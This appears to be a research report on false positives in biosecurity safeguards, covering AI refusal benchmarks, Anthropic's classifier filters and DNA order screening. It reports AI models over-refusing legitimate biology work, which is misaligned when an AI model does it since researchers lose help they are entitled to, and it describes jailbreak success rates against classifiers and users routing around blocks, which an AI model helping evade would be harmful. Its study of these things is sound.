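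The same experiment also produced more false positives. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 rejected 20% of routine tasks when asked to judge them, in addition to the 40% that the filter blocked. Asking a model to look for danger seems to make it flag more legitimate work as dangerous. A second stage of reasoning may therefore need its own threshold, because it can add false positives as well as correct the filter's mistakes.

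Wintermute and colleagues treat the refusal rate as a measure of strictness, because they don't expect even an ideal agent to accept every routine task. A system that refuses these tasks is stricter than the journals that published the methods. The rates may be slightly low, because about 10% of runs produced no usable result and the researchers counted those as not blocked.

### BioTIER's three classes

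SecureBio built *BioTIER* around a policy for who should receive which kinds of information. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. They fall into three classes:

- **Catastrophe Avoidance** (249 prompts) covers a narrow set of the most dangerous topics. Models should refuse these for everyone, apart from specially vetted safety testers.
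- **Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern** (149 prompts) covers research knowledge with notable potential for misuse. Models should refuse these for the general public but answer verified researchers.
- **Related Biology** (144 prompts) covers benign questions that models should always answer. Of these, 60 are safe questions about sensitive subjects, such as epidemiology, biosafety rules and the history of biological weapons policy.

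The team tested 52 models from ten developers and ran each prompt ten times. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 78.7%.

The models differed far more on the two high-risk classes, where refusal rates ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Models that refused the most dangerous prompts also tended to refuse the most benign ones, but a provider can make a model refuse more dangerous prompts without refusing many more benign ones. Between May and July 2026, after Google introduced a provider filter, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of high-risk prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on benign prompts changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. Over the same period, refusals of high-risk prompts fell by 15 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Grok 4.20, so a score may soon be out of date even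 if the model's name stays the same.

SecureBio argues that the strictest models mostly misjudge questions close to the risk boundary and rarely refuse truly benign biology. The detailed results largely support this. Sonnet 4.6 refused 33 benign prompts in at least seven of ten runs, and 23 of those were among the 60 prompts on sensitive subjects. But the other ten were among the 84 prompts on ordinary biology, including stem cells, structural biology and standard laboratory techniques, which is a false positive rate of about 12% on material far from any obvious risk boundary. By the same measure, Opus 4.7 refused 7 of the 84, or about 8%.

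The benchmark also tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filter. Even the strictest of these, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused only 47.1% of high-risk prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio therefore thinks strict safeguards on closed models alone provide little practical security, and estimates that these models are about four months ahead in capability. However, the test checks only whether an answer contains the requested content, not whether it is correct or usable.

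### Why the benchmarks disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers summarise their results. The median model in *RefusalBench* refused only 3.0% of benign prompts, so only a minority of models over-refused there too. The benchmarks also test different models. *BioTIER* includes many older, smaller or open-weight models with few safeguards, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, whereas *BioSecBench-Refusal* includes only recent models from four companies, all of which run provider filters. Even if most models rarely over-refuse, a scientist who depends on a strict one is still affected.

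The choice of models can't explain everything, because several models appear in more than one benchmark and score very differently.

| Model | Benign prompts refused in *RefusalBench* | Benign prompts refused in *BioTIER* |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | About 2% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | About 2% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 11–14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 23.7% |
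| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | About 2% or less |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 2–5% |

The benign prompts in *BioTIER* are mostly short and conceptual, such as how to distinguish antibodies produced by vaccination from those produced by infection. Weidener and colleagues asked for working protein design methods, which a person could more readily act on. The gap between the two studies narrows on *BioTIER*'s six benign protein engineering prompts, of which Sonnet 4.6 refused three and Opus 4.7 refused two. Six prompts are too few for a reliable rate, but the results suggest that models refuse protein design requests unusually often. Weidener and colleagues also cite an earlier test of agents that use protein design software, in which three of six leading models refused every task.

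Refusal rates also depend heavily on the questions asked. In an evaluation of an unreleased model, SecureBio reported that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refuse between 35% and 90% of its laboratory-knowledge questions on molecular biology and human pathogens. GPT-5.4 answered about 98% or more of the benign *BioTIER* prompts. Some of the laboratory questions concern dangerous pathogens, so not all of these refusals are false positives. But the results show that a model that readily explains biology may still refuse to help with practical work.

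Safeguards have many chances to stop an agent during a long task, while a *BioTIER* prompt needs only one answer. LatchBio, a company whose staff helped create *BioSecBench-Refusal*, observed this in Claude Fable 5.1. On LatchBio's biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came almost at once, but on its other biology benchmarks, most came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after it had run four commands. Fable 5.1's refusal rate also varied by harness. On SpatialBench-Verified, a test of data analysis in biology, it was 49.3% in one harness and 16.8% in another.

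Wintermute and colleagues treat tasks from published research as legitimate even when they involve toxins or pathogens, but *BioTIER* places general methods for engineering viruses in its dual-use class, where a model earns credit for refusing the general public. Opus 4.7 consistently refused 146 of the 149 prompts in that class. If every dual-use and benign prompt came from a legitimate researcher, the model would wrongly refuse 174 of 293, or about 59%, instead of the published 21%. That rate is within the range Wintermute and colleagues found for routine tasks. SecureBio's policy would avoid many of these refusals by giving verified researchers access, but researchers with access only to the public service would still face them.

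None of these explanations fits Kimi K2.6. It refused more than 90% of Weidener and colleagues' benign prompts but less than 30% of the high-risk prompts in *BioTIER*. The model itself probably does not refuse routine work on human proteins more readily than questions that experts chose for their danger, so a difference in hosting, settings or grading is a more likely cause. The RefusalBench measurement for this model needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

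All three groups wrote or selected their own prompts rather than sampling requests that biologists actually send. Their refusal rates can show that one model is stricter than another on a given kind of work, but not what share of a typical scientist's requests a model refuses, because that depends on how often the scientist asks for explanations, protein designs or help with pathogens.

### Tests of Claude Fable 5 and other recent models

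In June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test, tried Claude Fable 5 on 120 ordinary multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used collection. The safeguards blocked 43 questions (36%), including all 15 on high-school biology, 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine. They blocked none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

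Because the test compares two models on identical questions, it is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards caused the blocks, but it is weaker evidence of differences between subjects. The author emphasises that high-school biology was blocked more often than virology, but with 15 questions in each subject, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The overall figure of 36% also depends on the choice of subjects, half of which had no blocks.

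Anthropic meant to block almost all biology at launch, so most of the blocks on biology questions were probably deliberate over-blocking. The blocked chemistry questions are harder to explain that way. One was a standard physical chemistry question about how many phases can exist in equilibrium in a three-component mixture, and that block looks more like a classifier error. The test covered only the launch version, and Anthropic reported that its August 2026 update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

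Fallbacks can also hide refusals in published scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the company Vals AI in which Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused. With this fallback, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When refusals counted as failures, the score fell to 55.56%. The company's overall index, which covers many other kinds of work, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. An average across subjects can therefore hide how much less useful a safeguard makes a model in one field.

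Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, still refuse few of *BioTIER*'s benign prompts. In November, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reported that the company's new open-weight model, Beam, refused 2.8% of them, while 12 other models refused between 0% and 2.3%.

SecureBio's finding that open-weight models refuse less than half of high-risk prompts no longer holds for three models in the same results. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and GPT-oss 120B 61.3%, although none of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. Beam's low false positive rate again depends on how legitimate work is defined. It refused 67.3% of dual-use requests, so if those also came from legitimate researchers, its false positive rate would be about 36%.

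Reflection AI also found that a larger model can better separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In an early experiment, the company enlarged its safety-trained model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training, and kept the training data and method the same. On the company's own general safety test, over-refusals fell by 48.7%, while the model's success rate on harmful requests worsened by only 3.1%.

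Results for GPT-oss 120B give a rough idea of how much the testing method affects a score. SecureBio measured a refusal rate of 47.1% on the high-risk prompts, and Reflection AI measured 61.3%. The model's weights are public and fixed, so a change to the model can't explain the difference. The two teams used different graders, and Reflection AI's panel included GPT-oss 120B itself. The gap of 14 percentage points from hosting, settings and grading is about as large as the changes SecureBio recorded in GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 between May and July.

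## Deployed AI filters: what providers' own records show

Unlike benchmark researchers, AI companies see the requests biologists actually send. Anthropic has published refusal rates from its own traffic since 2025. The rates look very low, but most cover all users, not just biologists, and Anthropic has changed what it counts from one announcement to the next.

### Constitutional Classifiers and the two-stage design

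Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers. Staff write a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow. One example rule allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A Claude model then uses the rules to generate example conversations, and Anthropic trains the filters on them. To reduce false positives, the company adds harmless queries from a contractor to the training data.

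Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype refused too many harmless queries to be practical. In Anthropic's test of 10,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), an improved version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude app conversations, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This was not statistically significant, and the true increase could have been zero or twice as large. The filter also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

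Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper successor that works in two stages:

1. A "linear probe" checks every exchange. As a model writes, it produces internal numerical signals, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. The model computes these signals anyway, so the check costs almost nothing.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a specially trained version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the question and the answer together.
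3. The system combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

In Anthropic's system, as in OpenAI's two-stage filter, a flag at the first stage only triggers another check, so the first threshold can be low. OpenAI's first stage screens for the topic of biology, whereas Anthropic's screens for attempts to obtain harmful content. The researchers ran Anthropic's system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The first stage, a probe, passed about 5.5% of queries to the second, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. At those rates, the second stage would examine 55,000 of every million queries and refuse 500. The probe alone, at the same threshold, would refuse all 55,000.

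The table compares four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Share of real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate checks on question and answer | 0.073% | 0.019 | 100 |
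| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 0.009 | 150 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 0.036% | 0.009 | 28 |
| Two stages, with the probe | 0.050% | 0.005 | 3.5 |

Having a single classifier read the question and answer together roughly halved refusals. Adding a second stage left the refusal rate about the same and, along with other engineering improvements, greatly reduced the computation the filter needed. The version with the probe refused slightly more traffic but resisted attacks better.

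Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first filter's 0.38%. Compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for the older design, the drop is only about a third. The summary also says the 0.05% applies to harmless queries, but the researchers counted every query the system would have refused. Some of those were presumably harmful, so false positives made up less than 0.05% of traffic.

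These rates are also weak evidence of how often the filters wrongly flag scientific requests. For many of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of general chatbot conversations. This threshold limits false positives among ordinary users, but not among biologists. The researchers also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The second stage can correct some of these errors, but the probe still contributes more than half of the final score.

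### The launch of Fable 5 and the August revision

Anthropic's earlier filters blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it extended the block to most of biology and chemistry. The system sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and notified the user of the switch.

Anthropic said it adopted the broader block because it was concerned that well-resourced groups would use the model for highly risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, without any training for the task, models of Fable 5's class did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic argued that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

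Anthropic knew that the filter was too broad, but estimated that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This is a strong argument for the launch decision. If Anthropic had delayed Fable 5, biologists would have had to use Opus 4.8 anyway, so the broad filter left them little worse off than a delay would have, and everyone else got the new model sooner. The argument weakens once a narrower filter is feasible, because the broad filter then withholds help that Anthropic could safely provide. It also depends on blocked users getting an answer from the weaker model. Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API have to set up this fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request returns no answer.

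Criticism began almost immediately. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback was "sometimes comically" broad. The Next Web later wrote in *'Access versus catastrophe'* that Anthropic had accepted "a flood of false positives".

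The company was also under pressure to make its safeguards stricter. It suspended access to Fable 5 when a jailbreak technique led the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model was available again by 1 July, with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

Anthropic announced the narrower biology filter on 7 August, after asking experts inside and outside the company to comment on the rewritten constitution. In the company's own tests across its products, biology-related fallbacks fell by 85%. Fable 5 could now help many more people interpret lab results, understand symptoms or learn biology, and help healthcare professionals with more clinical tasks.

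Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and requests about them went to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* also lists drug design. The company's main reason was that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and might give a malicious user capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. It also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

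The 85% is a relative reduction, so readers can't tell from it how many biology requests still trigger a fallback. If the launch filter stopped nearly all biology requests and people kept asking the same kinds of questions, about 15% would still trigger one. But when Anthropic announced Fable 5.1, it described the change more narrowly, as an 85% reduction for benign requests about "elementary biology and medical questions". By that description, the figure doesn't cover research requests.

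The August announcement also gives no figure for harmful requests that the new filter misses. Anthropic checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Without miss rates from before and after the change, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a higher threshold.

Later releases changed less for biologists. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions among the improvements in Fable 5.1, launched on 1 September, but this was the reduction already made in August, measured from the original launch. The new change was in cybersecurity, where Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of its coding tool. Life science research still went to Opus models.

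Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still describes strong biology safeguards and directs biomedical researchers to an expanded verification programme. Approved organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions.

### A low overall rate can hide a high rate among biologists

A filter that stops very few requests overall may still stop a large share of those from one profession. The rate for any group of users follows from a simple formula:

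group's refusal rate = overall refusal rate × (group's share of refusals ÷ group's share of traffic)

The two-stage filter's published refusal rate of 0.05% is compatible with much higher rates for biology queries and for working life scientists. At that rate, a million queries would produce 500 refusals. If 1% of the queries (a hypothetical share) concerned biology, and all 500 refusals fell on those 10,000 queries, the filter would refuse 5% of them, a hundred times the overall rate. If working life scientists sent only 0.1% of all queries but received half of the refusals, the filter would refuse a quarter of their queries. The real rates are probably lower, because some refusals concern chemistry or stop genuine attacks.

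The same problem affects Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. That figure covers every subject, including cybersecurity. The next table assumes a million sessions, of which 2% concern biology and a tenth of those are professional research. It also assumes that the launch filter caught every biology session, that the August revision cut biology fallbacks by exactly 85%, and that all professional research remained blocked.

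| Sessions | Number | Biology fallbacks at launch | Biology fallbacks after August |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 1,000,000 | 20,000 (2%) | 3,000 (0.3%) |
| All biology | 20,000 | 20,000 (100%) | 3,000 (15%) |
| Health and education questions | 18,000 | 18,000 (100%) | 1,000 (5.6%) |
| Professional research | 2,000 | 2,000 (100%) | 2,000 (100%) |

In this example, the 5% claim holds even though the safeguards affect every biologist. The August revision then removes most of the fallbacks without helping professional researchers. The real numbers will differ, but tests of Fable 5 at launch found a similar contrast. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one testing company recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in a general index, while another found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

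Counting sessions also obscures how much work a fallback affects, as Heloir Yan pointed out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A one-question chat and an eight-hour automated job each count as one session. After a fallback in the Claude app, the weaker model keeps answering for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

A low false positive rate within biology wouldn't show that the filter rarely blocks legitimate research either, because the rate depends on how the company defines a false positive. According to its help page, Anthropic charges for biology requests that its filter blocks before the model produces any output, and does so to disrupt coordinated attacks. The page also lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. This implies that the company measures these rates by category, although the page doesn't give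 them. Since Anthropic counts dual-use research as correctly blocked, the rate could be close to zero even if the filter stopped every virologist, and they would also pay for the blocked requests.

Companies are also hard to compare because they count different things. GPT-6 Astra's 4.7% refusal rate on benign questions comes from SecureBio's biology test, while Anthropic's 0.05% covers a month of traffic on every subject. The almost hundredfold difference therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's safeguards are that much more intrusive. The rates in the previous section for Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok also come from outside benchmarks, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's traffic figures either.

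### Five cases that Anthropic could not classify

Even a company that reads its users' requests may not be able to tell which blocks were mistakes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases of biological research that could also support weapons development. The people involved had got around the company's restrictions on where it offers its models.

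| Research | What the filter did | Why the purpose was unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application to enhance properties of the chikungunya virus | Blocked it | The applicants appeared to be civilians, but a military institute was to do the work |
| A study of how bird flu adapts to mammals | Blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones | The results could help detect a natural pandemic strain or create one |
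| A grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | Let it through | The study aimed to weaken a virus, but others could use the findings to strengthen one |
| A collection of venom molecules and a system for improving them | Let most of it through | The stated aim was new medicines, but some of the molecules could paralyse |
| The computational redesign of several toxins | Let most of it through | The researcher presented the work as largely therapeutic but kept some agents' identities vague in progress reports |

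Anthropic describes the people involved as "working scientists" and doesn't assert that they intended harm. It banned the accounts, but that doesn't establish that the users intended harm. In the two toxin cases, for example, its stated reason was that the users were in regions it doesn't serve.

The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. The local broadcaster KEYT reported that all 35 involved potentially concerning activity, but Anthropic described most as "ordinary civilian science" and said some had notable dual-use potential. Engadget's headline, "Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research", goes well beyond the evidence. The article quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who called the cases "an incredibly nuanced situation". Because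 the search covered only one group of accounts, its results can't be used to estimate how common such research is among all users.

These cases make false positives difficult to count. Whether the blocked chikungunya application was a false positive depends on whether the research was meant for a vaccine or a weapon. Allowing the poxvirus application was likewise either correct or a missed harm. Anthropic can say whether each decision followed its policy, but it doesn't have the information to judge them by the purpose of the work.

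Even the scientists may not know the purpose of their research. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

Unclear cases affect some measures of error much more than others. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 of a million requests, and reviewers judge 900 to be legitimate and 20 to be harmful but can't classify the other 80. Depending on how many of the 80 were legitimate, the false positive rate is between 0.090% and 0.098%, while the positive predictive value could be from 2% to 10%. Unclear cases are also likely to cluster near the filter's threshold, where a provider most needs to know what share of requests are harmful.

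Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that providers also need information about accounts and institutions. The cases support the first point. They are weaker evidence about how often dual-use research is dangerous, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and most of the biological agents, so independent scientists can't check its judgement.

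An outside body with access to the records could do so. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says in an article about the report that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). Such a review would concentrate on dangerous capabilities, but it could also examine a sample of blocked requests.

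### Missed harms, lost users and unreported blocks

A filter's log lists only what it flagged, so a company that wants to find harmful requests the filter missed has to search the ones that passed. Random checks work poorly when harmful requests are rare. If a million requests include ten harmful ones and the filter misses all ten, a random sample of 10,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read about 260,000 requests.

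Companies therefore rely on staged attacks and targeted investigations. Cunningham and colleagues found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attack attempts on the two-stage system with the probe. That result measures how well the filter resists recruited testers trying to extract answers to eight set questions, and the miss rate among real users could be quite different. Anthropic's September investigation found concerning work that the filter had let through, but such a search can't establish how much more there was.

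Refusal counts can also fall because users leave. If half of the biologists on a service switched to a competitor, biology refusals would fall by about half even if the filter had not improved. In the chikungunya case, the scientists were using a platform that served dozens of life science researchers. The platform's developers responded to Claude's refusals by sending sensitive requests to another company's model. Those requests, whether harmful or legitimate, would no longer appear in Anthropic's refusal counts. Other biologists may never send a request, because Anthropic's help page advises them not to use Fable 5 for professional work.

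Many of the remaining users probably don't report wrongful blocks. Anthropic asks users to report them through a feedback button and uses the reports to narrow its filters, but someone who gets an adequate answer from the weaker model has little reason to complain. Users may also not realize that a block was a mistake, since the filter checks files, search results and stored memories as well as what they typed. The reports will therefore overrepresent people who were badly inconvenienced or who knew enough about the policy to object.

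Anthropic could learn more by having experts review a random sample of blocked requests, which is far easier than searching for missed harms because blocked requests are few and already logged. For Fable 5, it required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly so that it could identify false positives. In September it began to relax this rule because customers were concerned about privacy. Participating companies now keep the data on storage they control, and by default their own staff carry out any human review. This protects confidential research, but it means Anthropic will often depend on those companies to report mistaken blocks.

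## DNA order screening: two decades of flagged orders

DNA synthesis companies have dealt with false positives for about twenty years. When their software flags an order, a specialist normally reviews it, and staff can question the customer before deciding whether to ship. AI filters, by contrast, often refuse requests immediately.

Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace DNA order screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesized DNA. In the mid-2000s, private groups developed screening software that gene synthesis companies could use voluntarily. In 2007, the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI), a genomics research centre, proposed several ways to govern the industry. The US health department adapted one of those proposals into its 2010 guidance for companies, according to *DNA Synthesis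 and Biosecurity*, JCVI's page for a 2015 report by Sarah Carter and Robert Friedman. That guidance was not binding. *Screening State of Play* describes how the companies governed themselves through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group founded in 2009.

### How a company handles an order

Details differ between companies, but an order generally goes through these steps:

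1. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins.
2. If the software finds nothing of concern, the company makes the DNA and ships it.
3. If it finds a match, a specialist decides whether the sequence could contribute to harm or only resembles one that could.
4. If the concern remains, staff check who the customer is and why they need the sequence. They may look up the customer's publications, or ask for a grant award or a biosafety approval.
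5. The company ships the order, asks for more documents or refuses.

In the third step, a specialist corrects classifier errors by recognising that a flagged gene is harmless. In the fourth, the customer can show that a vaccine project needs a dangerous gene, so that the provider does not deliberately block a legitimate order.

The IGSC's rules leave most decisions to that fourth step. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019) reports that members supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit or industrial laboratories doing legitimate research. The only sequences it describes members agreeing not to make for anyone are those that best match variola, the smallpox virus. Diggans and Leproust both worked at Twist Bioscience, a large DNA manufacturer and IGSC member.

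### Why harmless orders get flagged

Screens flag harmless orders mainly because related bacteria inherit similar genes from a common ancestor. Every bacterium needs genes for basic tasks such as copying its DNA and making proteins, and a dangerous species often has nearly the same versions of these "housekeeping genes" as its harmless relatives. A screen that flags any sequence resembling a dangerous bacterium's DNA will therefore flag genes that have nothing to do with disease.

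Screening tools use several methods to avoid flagging harmless orders. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes the Common Mechanism, a free tool that now belongs to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation. One part searches public databases for the organism whose DNA or protein most closely matches the order, then checks whether that organism is on an international control list. Another part clears non-viral genes with a known harmless function, including genes that occur in thousands of bacterial species.

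SecureDNA, another free-standing screening system, deals with shared genes before any order arrives. According to the published version of *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, the developers build its database from stretches of controlled sequences, add variants that would probably still work, and remove every stretch that also occurs in harmless organisms or common laboratory tools. A match to the remaining stretches therefore can't be a housekeeping gene that a harmless organism shares letter for letter.

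Coincidence causes almost no false positives. DNA has four letters, so there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of 50 nucleotides, and an unrelated order has practically no chance of containing an exact copy of a hazardous one. In an earlier version, *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), the developers reported a test on real orders that supports this. SecureDNA flagged none of the orders for DNA data storage, which encode digital files and so have no biological origin. Every gene it flagged was closely related to the hazard it matched.

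The developers therefore reported zero random false alarms. If the same flags are judged by the purpose of the work, nearly all of them could be false positives, since a laboratory that orders a gene from a dangerous virus is usually studying the virus or making a vaccine against it. Some flagged sequences came from viruses that can infect people but are less dangerous than the relatives they resemble. Flagging those provides a safety margin much like the one in Anthropic's biology policy.

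### How many orders companies flag, and what a review costs

Estimates of the flag rate differ about sixfold. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* puts it at approximately 5% of synthetic DNA orders. In the SecureDNA test, 0.86% of sequences contained a potential hazard or a working variant of one. About 96% had no match, and the remaining 3% or so matched something but passed.

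Part of the gap may come from whether flags are counted per sequence or per order. One order can contain many sequences, and a flag on any of them holds up the order. If each sequence had an independent 0.86% chance of a flag, an order of six would have a 5% chance. In practice flags cluster, because one customer often orders many variants of the same gene. After allowing for such repeat orders, SecureDNA's developers estimated that their system would initially deny fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide.

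Because of this clustering, a few laboratories may also bear most of the interruptions. To address this, SecureDNA lets a laboratory apply once for an exemption that covers all its members. Software extracts a list of genes and organisms from the laboratory's research registration, and its biosafety officer approves the list.

Review costs are even less certain than flag rates:

| Source | What the figure covers | Time or cost per flag |
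|---|---|---|
| *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* | Expert review of the sequence and a check on the customer | Several hours |
| UK cost-benefit study (2025) | Sequence check | £0.53 |
| UK cost-benefit study (2025) | Customer check | £73 |
| European cost-benefit study (2026) | Customer check, assumed in the model | €100 |
| Some companies, as cited in the European study | Customer check | $20 |
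| Timed test with two human screeners (2026) | Search of public records and a first decision | 15.6 minutes, $14.04 |

The UK figures come from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. Acelas, Palya and colleagues cite them in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026), and also ran the timed test. Their $14.04 figure is low partly because it leaves out the sequence review and any correspondence with the customer after the first decision. It also assumes a wage of $54 an hour, based on customer service jobs at a DNA company. Interpreting a sequence match takes more expensive staff. Diggans and Leproust wrote in 2019 that it generally required someone with a doctorate in bioinformatics.

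Customer checks make up most of the cost in the UK estimate. The next table applies the estimate's £73 figure to 10,000 orders at three flag rates. The middle rate follows from the study's average of £0.95 per order for customer checks, assuming unflagged orders need none.

| Share of orders flagged | Flagged orders | Cost of customer checks | Cost spread over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | £36,500 | £3.65 |
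| 1.3% | 130 | £9,490 | £0.95 |
| 0.86% | 86 | £6,278 | £0.63 |

Going from the highest rate to the lowest would save about £3 per order. A company can also make each check cheaper. In the timed test, having the best AI model gather the information and a person make the decision cost $1.18 in total, about a twelfth as much as the manual check.

Most published figures show how many orders are flagged, but not how many of those companies finally refuse. The share refused would be the closest equivalent to an AI model's refusal rate. Without it, 5% can't be treated as the share of research that screening blocks, since many customers whose orders are flagged presumably get their DNA after a delay. A check that takes 15 minutes of staff time can hold up an experiment for much longer if the customer has to find a document or wait for a biosafety officer.

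### Who pays

The synthesis company is the first to pay for screening. *Safety by design* notes that the price of making DNA has fallen while the cost of screening it has not, so screening takes up a growing share of what a company earns on an order. Competitors that don't screen avoid this expense. Large companies can absorb the cost more easily than small ones, which may have to raise their prices.

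Companies also weigh the two kinds of error differently from their customers. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* notes that shipping a sequence without a required export licence can lead to severe fines and damage a company's reputation. A false alarm takes up the company's staff time, but the customer bears most of the loss from a stalled experiment. Under the expected-cost rule, a company that counts only its own losses would set its threshold too low. Competition limits this, because customers expect fast delivery and can buy elsewhere. A very low threshold can also cause misses, because reviewers tire of false alarms.

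Two cost-benefit studies, one of the UK and one of the EU, conclude that mandatory screening would be worth its cost. The UK study estimates about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Franz, Hovde and Weathers, who cite this estimate in *Competitive Compliance* (2026), expect broadly similar results in the United States. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) estimates €6 in benefits for every €1 spent and an average net benefit of €4.6 billion a year.

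The European study is more useful here because its costs include "research loss", the value of legitimate research that screening delays, changes, drives abroad or stops. Its two headline figures imply total costs of about €0.9 billion a year. SecureDNA's estimate of fewer than 100 initial denials a day comes to fewer than 36,500 a year worldwide. At €100 per review, even ten times as many would cost less than €40 million. Most of the modelled cost must therefore come from something other than reviewing flagged orders, probably lost research and general compliance work.

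That makes the weakest part of the model, its estimates of lost research, especially important. RAND based them on interviews and simplified assumptions about how organisations respond to higher costs, and they don't fully count long-term effects on innovation. Still, RAND finds that far more research would have to shrink or leave the EU than it expects before the policy did more harm than good. The estimated benefits depend on the probability and severity of rare disasters, which are as uncertain here as in Righetti's estimates for AI.

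### Minimum length and the choice of list

Governments have adjusted the sensitivity of DNA screening mainly by changing the minimum length of sequence that companies must check and the definition of a sequence of concern.

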